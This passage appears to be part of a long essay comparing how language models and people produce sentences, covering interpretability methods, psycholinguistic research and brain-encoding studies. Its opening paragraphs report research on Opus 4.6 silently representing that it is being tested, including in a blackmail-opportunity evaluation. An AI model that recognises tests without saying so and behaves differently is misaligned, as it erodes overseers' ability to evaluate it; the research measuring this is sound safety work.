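Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to measure how often Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested but doesn't say so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, no response mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

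Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness, which supports the interpretation. But in a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the written responses mentioned testing more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions didn't mention testing even next to the words where the model wrote that it might be in a test. So the percentages are useful for comparing sets of prompts, but they don't show how often the model suspects a test. All these checks come from Anthropic, although it has released versions for open models that others can examine.

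### When a self-report counts as evidence

Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to show introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, meaning the state it describes causes it, so a different state would have led to a different report. That influence must be internal and not pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just turn the state into words. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that a model meets this last condition.

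An accurate self-description is not enough to show that a model can explain its own writing. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it would write the same sentence if it had a different design and had been trained to write it. Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 would be accurate for a model that added that way, but Haiku would probably have given it whichever method it used.

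For someone who wants to know why a model wrote a sentence, it matters more that the model's explanation is grounded, meaning that it depends on the internal state it describes, than that the model truly introspects. A thermometer has no knowledge of its own state, but its reading is evidence because it changes with the temperature. In the J-space experiments, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed the sport the model named, which shows this dependence in a very simple report. If a model explains that it chose "rabbit" for the rhyme, a researcher could change the internal plan and see whether the explanation changes. The researcher would also have to keep the model from working out the new explanation by rereading its poem, as any other reader could.

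Lindsey ran a similar test by asking Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, then replacing its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" into the model before the false reply, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the answer depended on the model's earlier state. But when Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

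## How people produce sentences, and how far the comparison holds

People can't list the steps that brought a word like "bread" to mind either. Psychologists have worked out how people speak largely from their behavior, by collecting slips of the tongue, timing people as they name pictures and testing how far ahead they plan. The resulting theories describe steps that speakers never notice.

### From a message to a sound

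The most influential account of how people produce sentences comes from the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt. Suppose a woman wants to tell a friend that she poured some tea. She first forms a *message*, the content she wants to express. Forming it involves choices, such as whether to call the container a cup or her grandmother's china, and the best choice depends on what the friend knows.

She then selects words and arranges them grammatically. Levelt uses the term *lemma* for a word's grammatical properties without its sound. The lemma for "pour" specifies a verb that takes an object. Next she retrieves the sounds of each word and groups them into syllables. People seem to build the syllables afresh each time, because a word's syllables depend on the neighbouring words. In "they will select us", the "t" of "select" begins a new syllable, "tus". Finally, she articulates the words. In the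 theory, as *Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations* summarises it, speakers also monitor the content and sound of what they plan to say, and listen to what they actually say.

People do all this quickly and with few errors. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) reports that people produce two or three words a second in fluent conversation and can start to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds of seeing it. Levelt (1993) cites a count of 86 wrongly chosen words and 105 other slips in 200,000 words of speech, or about one error per thousand words.

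### What slips and delays reveal

A speaker who meant to say "he forgot it and left it behind" said "he left it and forgot it behind". He must already have had "left" available when he reached the first verb, three words before it was due. The two verbs swapped, but the rest of the sentence stayed as planned. This suggests that speakers prepare a grammatical frame with slots for particular kinds of word, and that a word can end up in the wrong slot.

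The American psycholinguist Merrill Garrett noticed in the 1970s that exchanges of sounds follow a different pattern. Speakers who say "rack pat" for "pack rat" exchange sounds between neighbouring words, and this happens whether or not the words are the same part of speech. Garrett inferred that speakers arrange words and sounds in separate steps.

Tip-of-the-tongue states also seem to separate the steps. Researchers can induce them by reading out definitions of rare words. People in this state know what they want to say but can't produce the word. Italian speakers, however, can often still give its grammatical gender. This fits the idea that people retrieve a word's grammar before its sound, although other researchers dispute that interpretation.

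Levelt's own approach relied more on timing. When people name a picture of a sheep with the word "goat" printed on it, they start later than when the printed word is "chair". Ardi Roelofs's computer model of the theory explains this by competition. Each candidate word has an activation, which here means a theoretical strength rather than a number anyone has read from a brain. In each short interval:

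chance of selecting "sheep" = activation of "sheep" / total activation of all candidates

If the picture gives "sheep" an activation of 6, "goat" 3 and "llama" 1, the chance of selecting "sheep" in each interval is 6/10, or 0.6. If the activations stay the same, selection takes an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, intervals. If the printed word raises "goat" from 3 to 8, the chance falls to 0.4 and the average wait rises to 2.5 intervals. The picture does not activate an unrelated word such as "chair". If printing "chair" instead adds only 2 to the original total, the average wait is 2 intervals.

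The formula resembles softmax, which also divides one candidate's strength by the total. But a language model uses the result to choose a word, while in Roelofs's model it mainly determines how long the speaker takes to produce the right word, because a checking mechanism normally stops "goat" from replacing "sheep".

Gary Dell, an American psychologist, developed a different theory by starting from speech errors instead of delays. *Advances in experimental psychopatholinguistics* explains that the connections in Levelt's account run one way, from the idea to the spoken word. Dell's theory has them run both ways, so the sounds of a word can influence which word a speaker selects. When someone means to say "cat", the idea of a small furry animal also slightly activates "rat". The sounds of "cat" then send activation back to every word that contains them, so "rat" gets a second boost. "Dog"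 gets a boost only from its meaning, and "mat" only from its sound. This explains why slips that resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound are more common than chance would predict.

Levelt's theory can explain the same slips by monitoring. A speaker who checks her inner speech is more likely to fail to notice the error "rat" than "mat" in a sentence about pets. Both theories therefore fit one of the best-known facts about speech errors. *Language Production and Prediction in a Parallel Activation Model* reviews more recent accounts that challenge an assumption Levelt and Dell share. These accounts propose that a word's meaning, grammar and sound become active in parallel instead of one after another. Decades of research have produced a useful description of speaking, but researchers have not yet settled on a mechanism.

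### How far ahead speakers plan

In the 1990s, Antje Meyer asked people to describe pairs of objects in sentences such as "the arrow is next to the bag" while they heard a distracting word. They started speaking later if the distractor was related in meaning to either noun. They started sooner if it sounded like the first noun, but not if it sounded like the second. Before they began to speak, they had apparently chosen both nouns but prepared the sound of only the first.

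People prepare the beginning of a word first. In another of Meyer's experiments, people learned pairs of words and had to give the second when they saw the first. They answered faster when all the answers in a set shared their first syllable, as "loner", "local" and "lotus" do, but were no faster when the answers shared only their last syllable.

How far people plan also depends on the circumstances. Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002) had people answer sums in short sentences. Without time pressure, speakers mostly finished the calculation before they started to speak, but with a deadline they did part of it while speaking. A single figure for how far ahead people plan would therefore be misleading, as it would be for language models.

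### How little speakers notice

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had memorised "ocean" with "moon", which should make them more likely to think of Tide, an American brand. Averaged over eight such pairs, the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% of responses. When asked to explain their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

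In another experiment, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The share choosing each pair, from left to right, was 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about why anyone would make them. An outsider could apply the same theories just as well, so these explanations would fail the test of privileged access that researchers have applied to language models.

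Critics thought this conclusion went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that such effects appear only when a researcher compares groups, which a participant can't do. In the detergent experiment, about half of the students who gave the expected answer would probably have given it anyway, so the word pairs may not have affected their choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers compared the stockings from left to right and slightly preferred the latest pair they had examined. If so, position mattered only because it determined the order of comparison, and the shoppers weren't wrong to say they hadn't chosen by position. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people are more reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain afterwards what caused their behavior.

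Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided some of these problems by changing the outcome of a choice. In 2005 they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. Some justified their choice by citing features, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

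The choice had no consequences for the participants, though, and some may have forgotten a face they had seen for only a few seconds. People who invent an explanation for a choice they never made may also still explain their real choices correctly. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but before some participants received the photograph, a trained interviewer helped them recall how they had made their choice. These participants noticed the swap in 80% of cases. People can therefore recall much more than they usually do, at least soon after a simple choice.

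A later experiment from the same group as the choice-blindness study came closer to ordinary speech. Andreas Lind and colleagues (2014) had people name colours aloud while wearing headphones. Sometimes the speakers heard a recording of their own voice saying a different colour, timed to replace what they had just said. When the timing was best, they missed about two thirds of the substitutions, and in 85% of those cases they took the inserted word for their own. The task demanded a lot of attention and the headphones masked the real voice, so people are probably harder to fool in conversation. But the result suggests that speakers learn what they have said partly by listening to themselves. That would be surprising if they always compared their words with a clear message formed in advance.

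### What writing adds

A writer can delete a wrong word, which a speaker can only correct aloud, and can also reread a page and decide that its purpose was wrong. In the early 1980s, Linda Flower and John Hayes asked writers to think aloud as they worked and found that the writers moved back and forth between planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing. They often discovered new goals by reading what they had written.

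In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, describes in unusual detail how he wrote an 18-line poem, "The Sifter". In May 2025 he watched a television drama in which a dying prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had burned down two months earlier, and he had watched people sift through the ruins of his town. He decided on his title and theme within a few minutes.

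He then made little progress for three months. He wanted to include fragments of memory but couldn't see how such disorganised material would fit into formal verse. In July, sea grass swaying off a Swedish island reminded him of classical Chinese poetry, which he had once translated. He decided to alternate rhymed stanzas with short, bare ones. Several weeks later, he finished the poem in a few days.

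His revisions affected the meaning as well as the wording. He had started in the first person but introduced a "you" to create distance. He rejected "drifter" as too obvious a rhyme for "sifter". Looking for a rhyme for "rake", he found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, which led him to the image of last year's first snowflake. The rhyme word shaped what came before it, somewhat as "rabbit" did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet. He had intended a poem about resignation, but noticed after finishing that the ending was more hopeful.

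Holyoak gave the prince's words to GPT-5, then OpenAI's current model, and asked for a poem of the same length. It finished in well under a minute. Two expert readers, who weren't told which poem was which, both identified the machine's and thought it bland. Two people guessing would both be right a quarter of the time, so their comments are more informative than their correct answers. The human poet also had months to revise, while GPT-5 was given a single request. The comparison illustrates how the two processes differed, but it doesn't establish how well a model would write if it had to produce and criticise several drafts.

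Holyoak calls introspection psychology's most disreputable method and says unconscious activity no doubt played a part. He checked his memory against dated events and notes he made immediately after finishing. These support his account of what he decided and when, but they can't explain why sea grass brought Chinese poetry to mind.

### Comparing the two processes

Researchers can observe far more of what happens inside a model than inside a brain. Detailed recordings from inside the human brain come mostly from patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and even several hundred electrodes cover only a tiny fraction of its neurons.

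Researchers who study models can also intervene much more freely than those who study people. Anthropic's researchers could replace the idea of Texas with California inside a model and run the same sentence again. Surgeons can briefly disrupt a patient's speech by stimulating the surface of the brain, but nobody can return a speaker to the moment before a word and change only one idea. This is why psychologists rely heavily on averages over many people and trials.

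The opposites experiment found something in Haiku that is partly like Levelt's message. The model represented the meaning separately from the language of the answer, which resembles the step from a concept to a word. But a speaker's message normally includes something she wants a particular listener to know. The experiments on Haiku show only that the model represents some content before it produces the word, not that it intends to communicate.

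Speakers in Meyer's experiment had chosen a noun several words before they said it. The best-supported cases of planning in language models reach about as far ahead, but a similar distance doesn't show a similar mechanism. A person can also keep the point of a whole speech in mind while planning the sound of only the next word or so, and nobody has demonstrated an equivalent in a language model.

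Speakers can catch some errors before they say them. In experiments designed to induce slips of the tongue, people made fewer slips that would have produced an obscenity, so they must have checked their inner speech. A model's basic loop never removes a token, but the model can write a correction afterwards, as a speaker can. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, it can also draft and revise its answer, which is closer to how people write.

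Purposes are the hardest part of the comparison to test. Holyoak wrote because he likes writing poetry, was thinking about old age and had lost his house in a fire, while GPT-5 wrote because he asked it to. But people also write on request, and the difference between these two poems can't show what a model could want. Holyoak argues that AI systems have no self to express, a philosophical claim that goes well beyond his evidence. His account does show that his purpose changed as he worked, and that much of what changed it happened away from the page.

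### Predicting brain activity from a model

Another way to compare people with models is to check whether the activations of one predict the activity of the other. Researchers give a model the same words that a person reads, hears or says, then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to the signal at one place in the brain:

predicted signal = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The *x* values summarise the model's activations at a word, and the β values are fitted weights. The researchers then test the predictions on words left out of the fitting. The method resembles a linear probe, except that it predicts a brain signal instead of a label.

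Most such studies concern reading or listening, but Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, also covered speaking. They recorded four epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons, as they talked freely with family, friends and hospital staff. The roughly 100 hours of recordings include about 230,000 words that the patients said and 290,000 that they heard.

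The model was mainly Whisper, which converts speech to text and has one part that processes sound and another that produces words. Activations from the word part predicted signals at 154 of the 644 electrodes during speaking and 135 during listening. GPT-2, which processes only text, gave similar results. In areas associated with higher-level language, the correlations between predicted and actual signals reached about 0.25, explaining about 6% of the variation in the signal. The sound part of the model reached 0.5, or 25%, in areas for hearing and movement. These results are impressive for unscripted conversation, but they leave most of the signal unexplained.

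The timing fits the order of Levelt's stages. When patients spoke, the word part of the model best predicted activity in a frontal language area about 500 milliseconds before the word began. The sound part best predicted activity in areas that control movement about 200 milliseconds before the word began. When patients listened, the order reversed. The hearing areas peaked soon after the word began, and the frontal area peaked about 200 milliseconds later. Activity about 300 milliseconds before a spoken word seemed to contain information about its whole sequence of sounds, so speakers may prepare an entire word before they start to say it.

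Goldstein and colleagues offer two interpretations. The model may be a good tool for translating between two different codes, or the brain and the model may share computational principles. Their arguments for the second include that a simple weighted sum of the model's activations predicted the brain signals, and that the activations did so better than phonemes, parts of speech and similar categories. But predicting one system from a weighted sum of the other shows only that the two contain related information. Some relation is unsurprising because both were processing the same conversation, and nobody intervened in either system to test whether the information played the same role in both.

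The information that language models and brains share may also be quite simple. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined three reading and listening datasets from an influential 2021 study, which had reported that GPT-2 XL could account for all the explainable variation in one of them. They found that the original method picked test sentences at random, which left them scattered among the training sentences. Brain signals change slowly, so the signal for one sentence resembles the signals for its neighbours, and a statistical method can exploit this. Under this procedure, features that encoded only which moments were close together, and nothing about language, predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did.

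They then tested on whole passages that were not in the training set and measured how much of GPT-2 XL's success simpler features could explain. The table shows the effect of adding one kind of feature at a time, for two experiments in which people read short passages.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81% | 90% |
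| Plus which sense of the word applies | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Length, position and fixed word meanings accounted for most of the match. In the same experiments, length and position alone explained nearly everything an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict, which undermines the suggestion that the transformer's design is naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data for each participant and that complex features might matter more in larger datasets.

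Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended this criticism to more models and datasets, but they note that many studies avoid these problems. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who has published with Goldstein, agrees that random splitting affected certain results "from a particular thread of papers". The study of everyday conversation avoided that mistake by testing its predictions on separate stretches of recording. But it compared the model with phonemes and parts of speech, not with word rate or position.

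Some evidence also suggests a match beyond fixed word meanings. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* compares a model's activations with brain recordings from three people listening to a podcast. The model's context-dependent activations matched the pattern of similarities among the brain's responses to words better than fixed word vectors did.

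Stricter tests give less encouraging results. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required models to pass several controls at once, such as predicting brain activity better than random features and better than the model's own activations shifted in time. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. The paper is a single-author preprint. In one of its datasets, even another person's brain activity failed a related check, so failing the test doesn't rule out a real similarity. For now, brain prediction is good evidence that models capture some information relevant to human language, but weak evidence that they produce sentences the way people do.

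### "People are black boxes too"

Defenders of language models sometimes answer worries about opacity by pointing out that people are opaque too. We can't trace how a colleague chose a word, and her own explanation may be wrong, yet we rely on what she writes. They conclude that demanding more from a machine would be unfair.

The experiments on speech and choice support the first part of this argument. If we could trust only writers whose mental processes had been fully explained, we could trust nobody. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard and should ask for the kind of explanation people give one another. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Human opacity shows that complete transparency can't be a general condition of trust, but it doesn't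 settle their disagreement over how much transparency to demand.

They also don't show that the two processes are alike. Haiku described the school method of addition after adding in another way, and Nisbett and Wilson's students praised a detergent's box after memorising a word pair. Both explanations sound plausible and may omit a cause, but this similarity between the explanations doesn't show whether Haiku and the students arrived at their answers in similar ways.

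People and models can both be opaque without being equally trustworthy. We trust a colleague on evidence such as her record, what she stands to lose by misleading us, and long experience of how people with her training tend to fail. Some of that evidence doesn't transfer to a model. If a person does well in a multiple-choice exam, we usually assume that she can also reason a little about the subject. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its exam scores after researchers removed the internal states it needed for unspoken reasoning. The model was artificially altered, but the result shows why a familiar sign of competence may mean something different in a machine. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations, whereas different people's mistakes are at least partly independent.

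To decide whether to trust a model, researchers can also test it in ways that no employer could test a member of staff. They can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, compare its explanation with its activations, and test a correction before anyone relies on it. Whether a model deserves as much trust as a person on a particular job, such as summarising medical records, depends on how often each makes serious errors and how easily someone else can catch them.

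## What current methods leave unexplained

Researchers' most detailed explanations of a model's output each cover one token, and a page of prose has several hundred.

### From one token to a paragraph

Suppose someone asks a model whether to pour the tea or the milk first, and it writes a 200-token paragraph in favour of pouring the tea first. A researcher could build an attribution graph for every token. At two hours per graph, studying them all would take 400 hours, and many would concern details such as why "the" follows "into". Together, the graphs still might not explain why the paragraph favours pouring the tea first.

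To explain the paragraph, the researcher would have to identify the few points where the text could have gone differently, and what the model might have written there instead, such as a recommendation to add milk first. She would also have to separate what the model carried forward in its activations from what it reread in its own text. Once "tea first" is on the page, the model may write reasons for it just because it is there. To test this, she could change the words to "milk first" and have the model continue many times. If it justified milk equally well, the reasons in the original paragraph probably didn't lead to the recommendation.

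Attempts to explain whole paragraphs have fallen far short. *ParaScopes* often recovers a paragraph's topic from the activations just before the paragraph begins, but not the reasons for its sentences. A natural language autoencoder can describe the model's state at any token, but it doesn't trace how one state caused another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest merging the attribution graphs of related prompts, but this would explain a model's general methods better than it would explain a particular paragraph.

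### What the features miss

Even for one token, the explanation is incomplete. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku did not reproduce about a fifth of the neuron blocks' output, and that figure is a poor guide to how important the missing part is.

Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 10. A feature for sarcasm is active at one token in 10,000, where it adds 10 units along its own direction. It contributes about 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the variance, or 0.1% of the total. A dictionary without this feature could still explain 99.9% of the variance, but at the sarcastic token, the missing feature might determine which word the model writes.

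*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features to test how much sparse autoencoders miss. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The share recovered could be quite different for a language model, where nobody has a list of true features to check against.

An autoencoder can also give a misleading description without leaving an obvious gap. Barez and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a more general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. Someone reading the list of active features would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

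Small errors also add up over a long text. If a simplified model chose the same token as the original 99% of the time, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 200-token passage only about 13% of the time. Most purposes don't require an exact match, since a different word may leave the meaning unchanged, but a missing "not" could reverse the rest of the argument.

Larger dictionaries tend to reduce the error, but they take more computation to train. The number of parameters in a set of cross-layer transcoders grows roughly with the square of the model's depth. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a set for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor. They also point out that researchers measured how faithfully these transcoders imitate a model mainly on short passages like those used in training. The imitation seems to be better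 for grammar and factual recall than for complex reasoning.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well short descriptions of its features predict when they activate. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what scores an autoencoder would get on a network that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions:

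- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread
- the same randomised model, but with the trained tables that convert tokens into numbers and back
- a control in which the trained model received new random numbers for every token, so that even two occurrences of "tea" had nothing in common

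They trained separate autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature based on texts that activated it. The same model then received only the description and some text with certain tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

For the largest models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also similar for both in many settings.

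Every "tea" starts from the same embedding, even in a random network, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "tea", and the description "the word 'tea'" will predict well when that feature responds. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, but the standard scores did not capture this difference.

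Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder's features reflect anything the model has learned, and they recommend routine comparisons with random networks. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Their criticism applies less to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was not tied to particular tokens and changed what the model wrote.

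### Two circuits for one function

Different circuits could turn on a light when exactly one of its two switches is up. One could check whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, then turn on the light if only the first is true. Another could check whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, then turn on the light if either is true.

| Switches up | At least one? | Both? | Only left? | Only right? | Light |
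|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Off |
| Left | Yes | No | Yes | No | On |
| Right | Yes | No | No | Yes | On |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | Off |

Nobody could tell these circuits apart by using the switches, but changing something inside them should help. With both switches up, forcing the "both" check to output "no" would turn on the light in the first circuit, whereas the second has no such check to change.

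In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to compute this function. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical checks in about 536 consistent ways on average.

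A single neuron can have more than one interpretation because its activation is a number, and someone has to decide which values mean "yes". Suppose a neuron counts how many of two switches are up, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher treats 1 and 2 as "yes", the neuron indicates whether at least one switch is up. If she treats only 2 as "yes", it indicates whether both are up.

Interventions also didn't settle which algorithm a network was using. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. They swapped those values between runs and compared the network's output with what the algorithm predicted. They found 159 arrangements in which the output always matched the prediction, including some for each algorithm.

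When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, though the decline levelled off at about four. A language model uses the same neurons for a great many tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations. They argue, however, that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to demonstrate it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

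The totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations. If a network has a spare copy of a mechanism, both descriptions can be true. But a circuit that works on its own is not necessarily the one the whole network uses, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't guarantee a match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also have to show why the parts they left out don't matter.

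### Different seeds, different features

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same texts in the same order. Only the random starting values differed. They paired the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with those in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1 to those of the same partner.

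"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that autoencoders differing only in their random seed shared just 42% of their features. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on a Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher who used a different seed might never have learned that such a feature existed.

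Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older design, which penalises feature activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, was more consistent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is partly reassuring. The features that reappear across runs with different random seeds contribute most to rebuilding the activations and predicting tokens. Those that don't reappear have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Several unstable features together can also cover the same space in every run, although each run divides it differently. In the same way, any position on a map can be described using north and east or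 using northeast and northwest.

An explanation that relies on stable features is therefore safer than one would expect from the 30% figure. But rare details of wording can matter a great deal in writing, and a feature with little effect on average may still matter in one sentence. Barez and colleagues mention a more radical remedy, retraining the language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the features' directions nearly at right angles. This makes the division into features closer to unique, but the resulting explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

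### A mapping that fits any algorithm

Interventions may seem the best protection against mistaking noise for a mechanism, because random networks don't write sensible text. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of this kind of test and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. In such a test, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for the part of the model's state that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then uses activation patching to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

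The result depends on how freely the researcher can choose what counts as a part. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. If they copied in the value from a sentence where the first person was the giver, the model should write "Kristi" instead.

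To find the variable, they trained a reversible transformation φ of the model's activations:

new state = φ⁻¹(φ(original state), with some entries copied from φ(other state))

One way to test whether a language model represents a variable is to transform its activations with a function φ, swap the part thought to encode the variable with the same part from another input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. If φ only rotates the activations, the variable has to lie along fixed directions, as a linear probe assumes. When φ was a neural network, the swaps gave the predicted output perfectly, even in Pythia models with random weights that couldn't do the task.

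Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm that gives the right answers and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to distinguish all inputs and that, for any output, each layer has some state that produces it. Roughly, a complicated enough φ can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer and select a state that makes the network output it. A powerful probe can similarly compute an answer itself from information in the activations.

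Restricting the transformation φ to rotations prevents this, but it also rules out any variable that the model stores in a more complicated form. Testing on new cases gives some protection. The trained transformations worked on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed on names that were not in the training set, so they probably don't explain how the model handles names in general.

This objection applies much less to the experiment that replaced Texas with California in Haiku, because nobody had trained the California features to make the model answer "Sacramento".

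### Practical tests

When several explanations fit the same evidence, researchers can still test which methods are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in user prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are far simpler and need less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

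*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes built on autoencoder features with other simple methods under difficult conditions. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The features also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers later got similar results without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they had hoped autoencoders would do better, and that early successes repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. They add that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical value.

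Earlier successes need the same scrutiny. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to remove a gender bias from a classifier, but deleting gendered words turned out to work well on that task too.

Benchmarks have made such comparisons more systematic. Barez and colleagues describe AxBench, which measures how well different methods steer a model towards a given concept, and SAEBench, which combines reconstruction scores with tasks such as removing gender bias. They distinguish *pragmatic interpretability*, which focuses on such measurable tasks, from *ambitious interpretability*, which aims to fully understand a model's mechanisms.

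Researchers who aim to fully reverse engineer a model have a reasonable reply to the negative results on autoencoders. Detecting harmful intent suits a probe because researchers know what they are looking for and can label examples. Autoencoders are meant to find things nobody has thought to label, and Barez and colleagues themselves recommend supervised methods for known concepts. A probe can also detect a harmful request without explaining how the model decides to refuse it. Full reverse engineering does not have to rely on autoencoders either, and Cammarata hopes to achieve it by studying neurons directly.

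The reply would be more convincing with examples of discoveries that simpler methods had missed. A method that finds unexpected things can't be judged only on familiar tasks, but without any practical test it is hard to tell a real discovery from a plausible description. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* doesn't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

### What would count as an explanation

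A good explanation should predict what the model will do in cases that played no part in producing it. Barez and colleagues propose testing this on people:

gain = chance of a correct prediction with the explanation − chance without it

If people predict a model's output correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 85% of the time with one, the gain is 25 percentage points. The people without the explanation should still be able to study the model's earlier output. Otherwise the test might only show that some information is better than none.

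The explanation should also survive interventions. Barez and colleagues measure whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the component / normal performance

By this formula, the subject-verb circuit in pythia-1b has a necessity of 0.78. Researchers should compare such a result with the effect of removing random components of the same size, check how much removing the circuit harms other behaviour, and repeat the analysis with different seeds and paraphrased prompts. There is no general theory of how high the scores must be. An explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may also be useless to anyone else.

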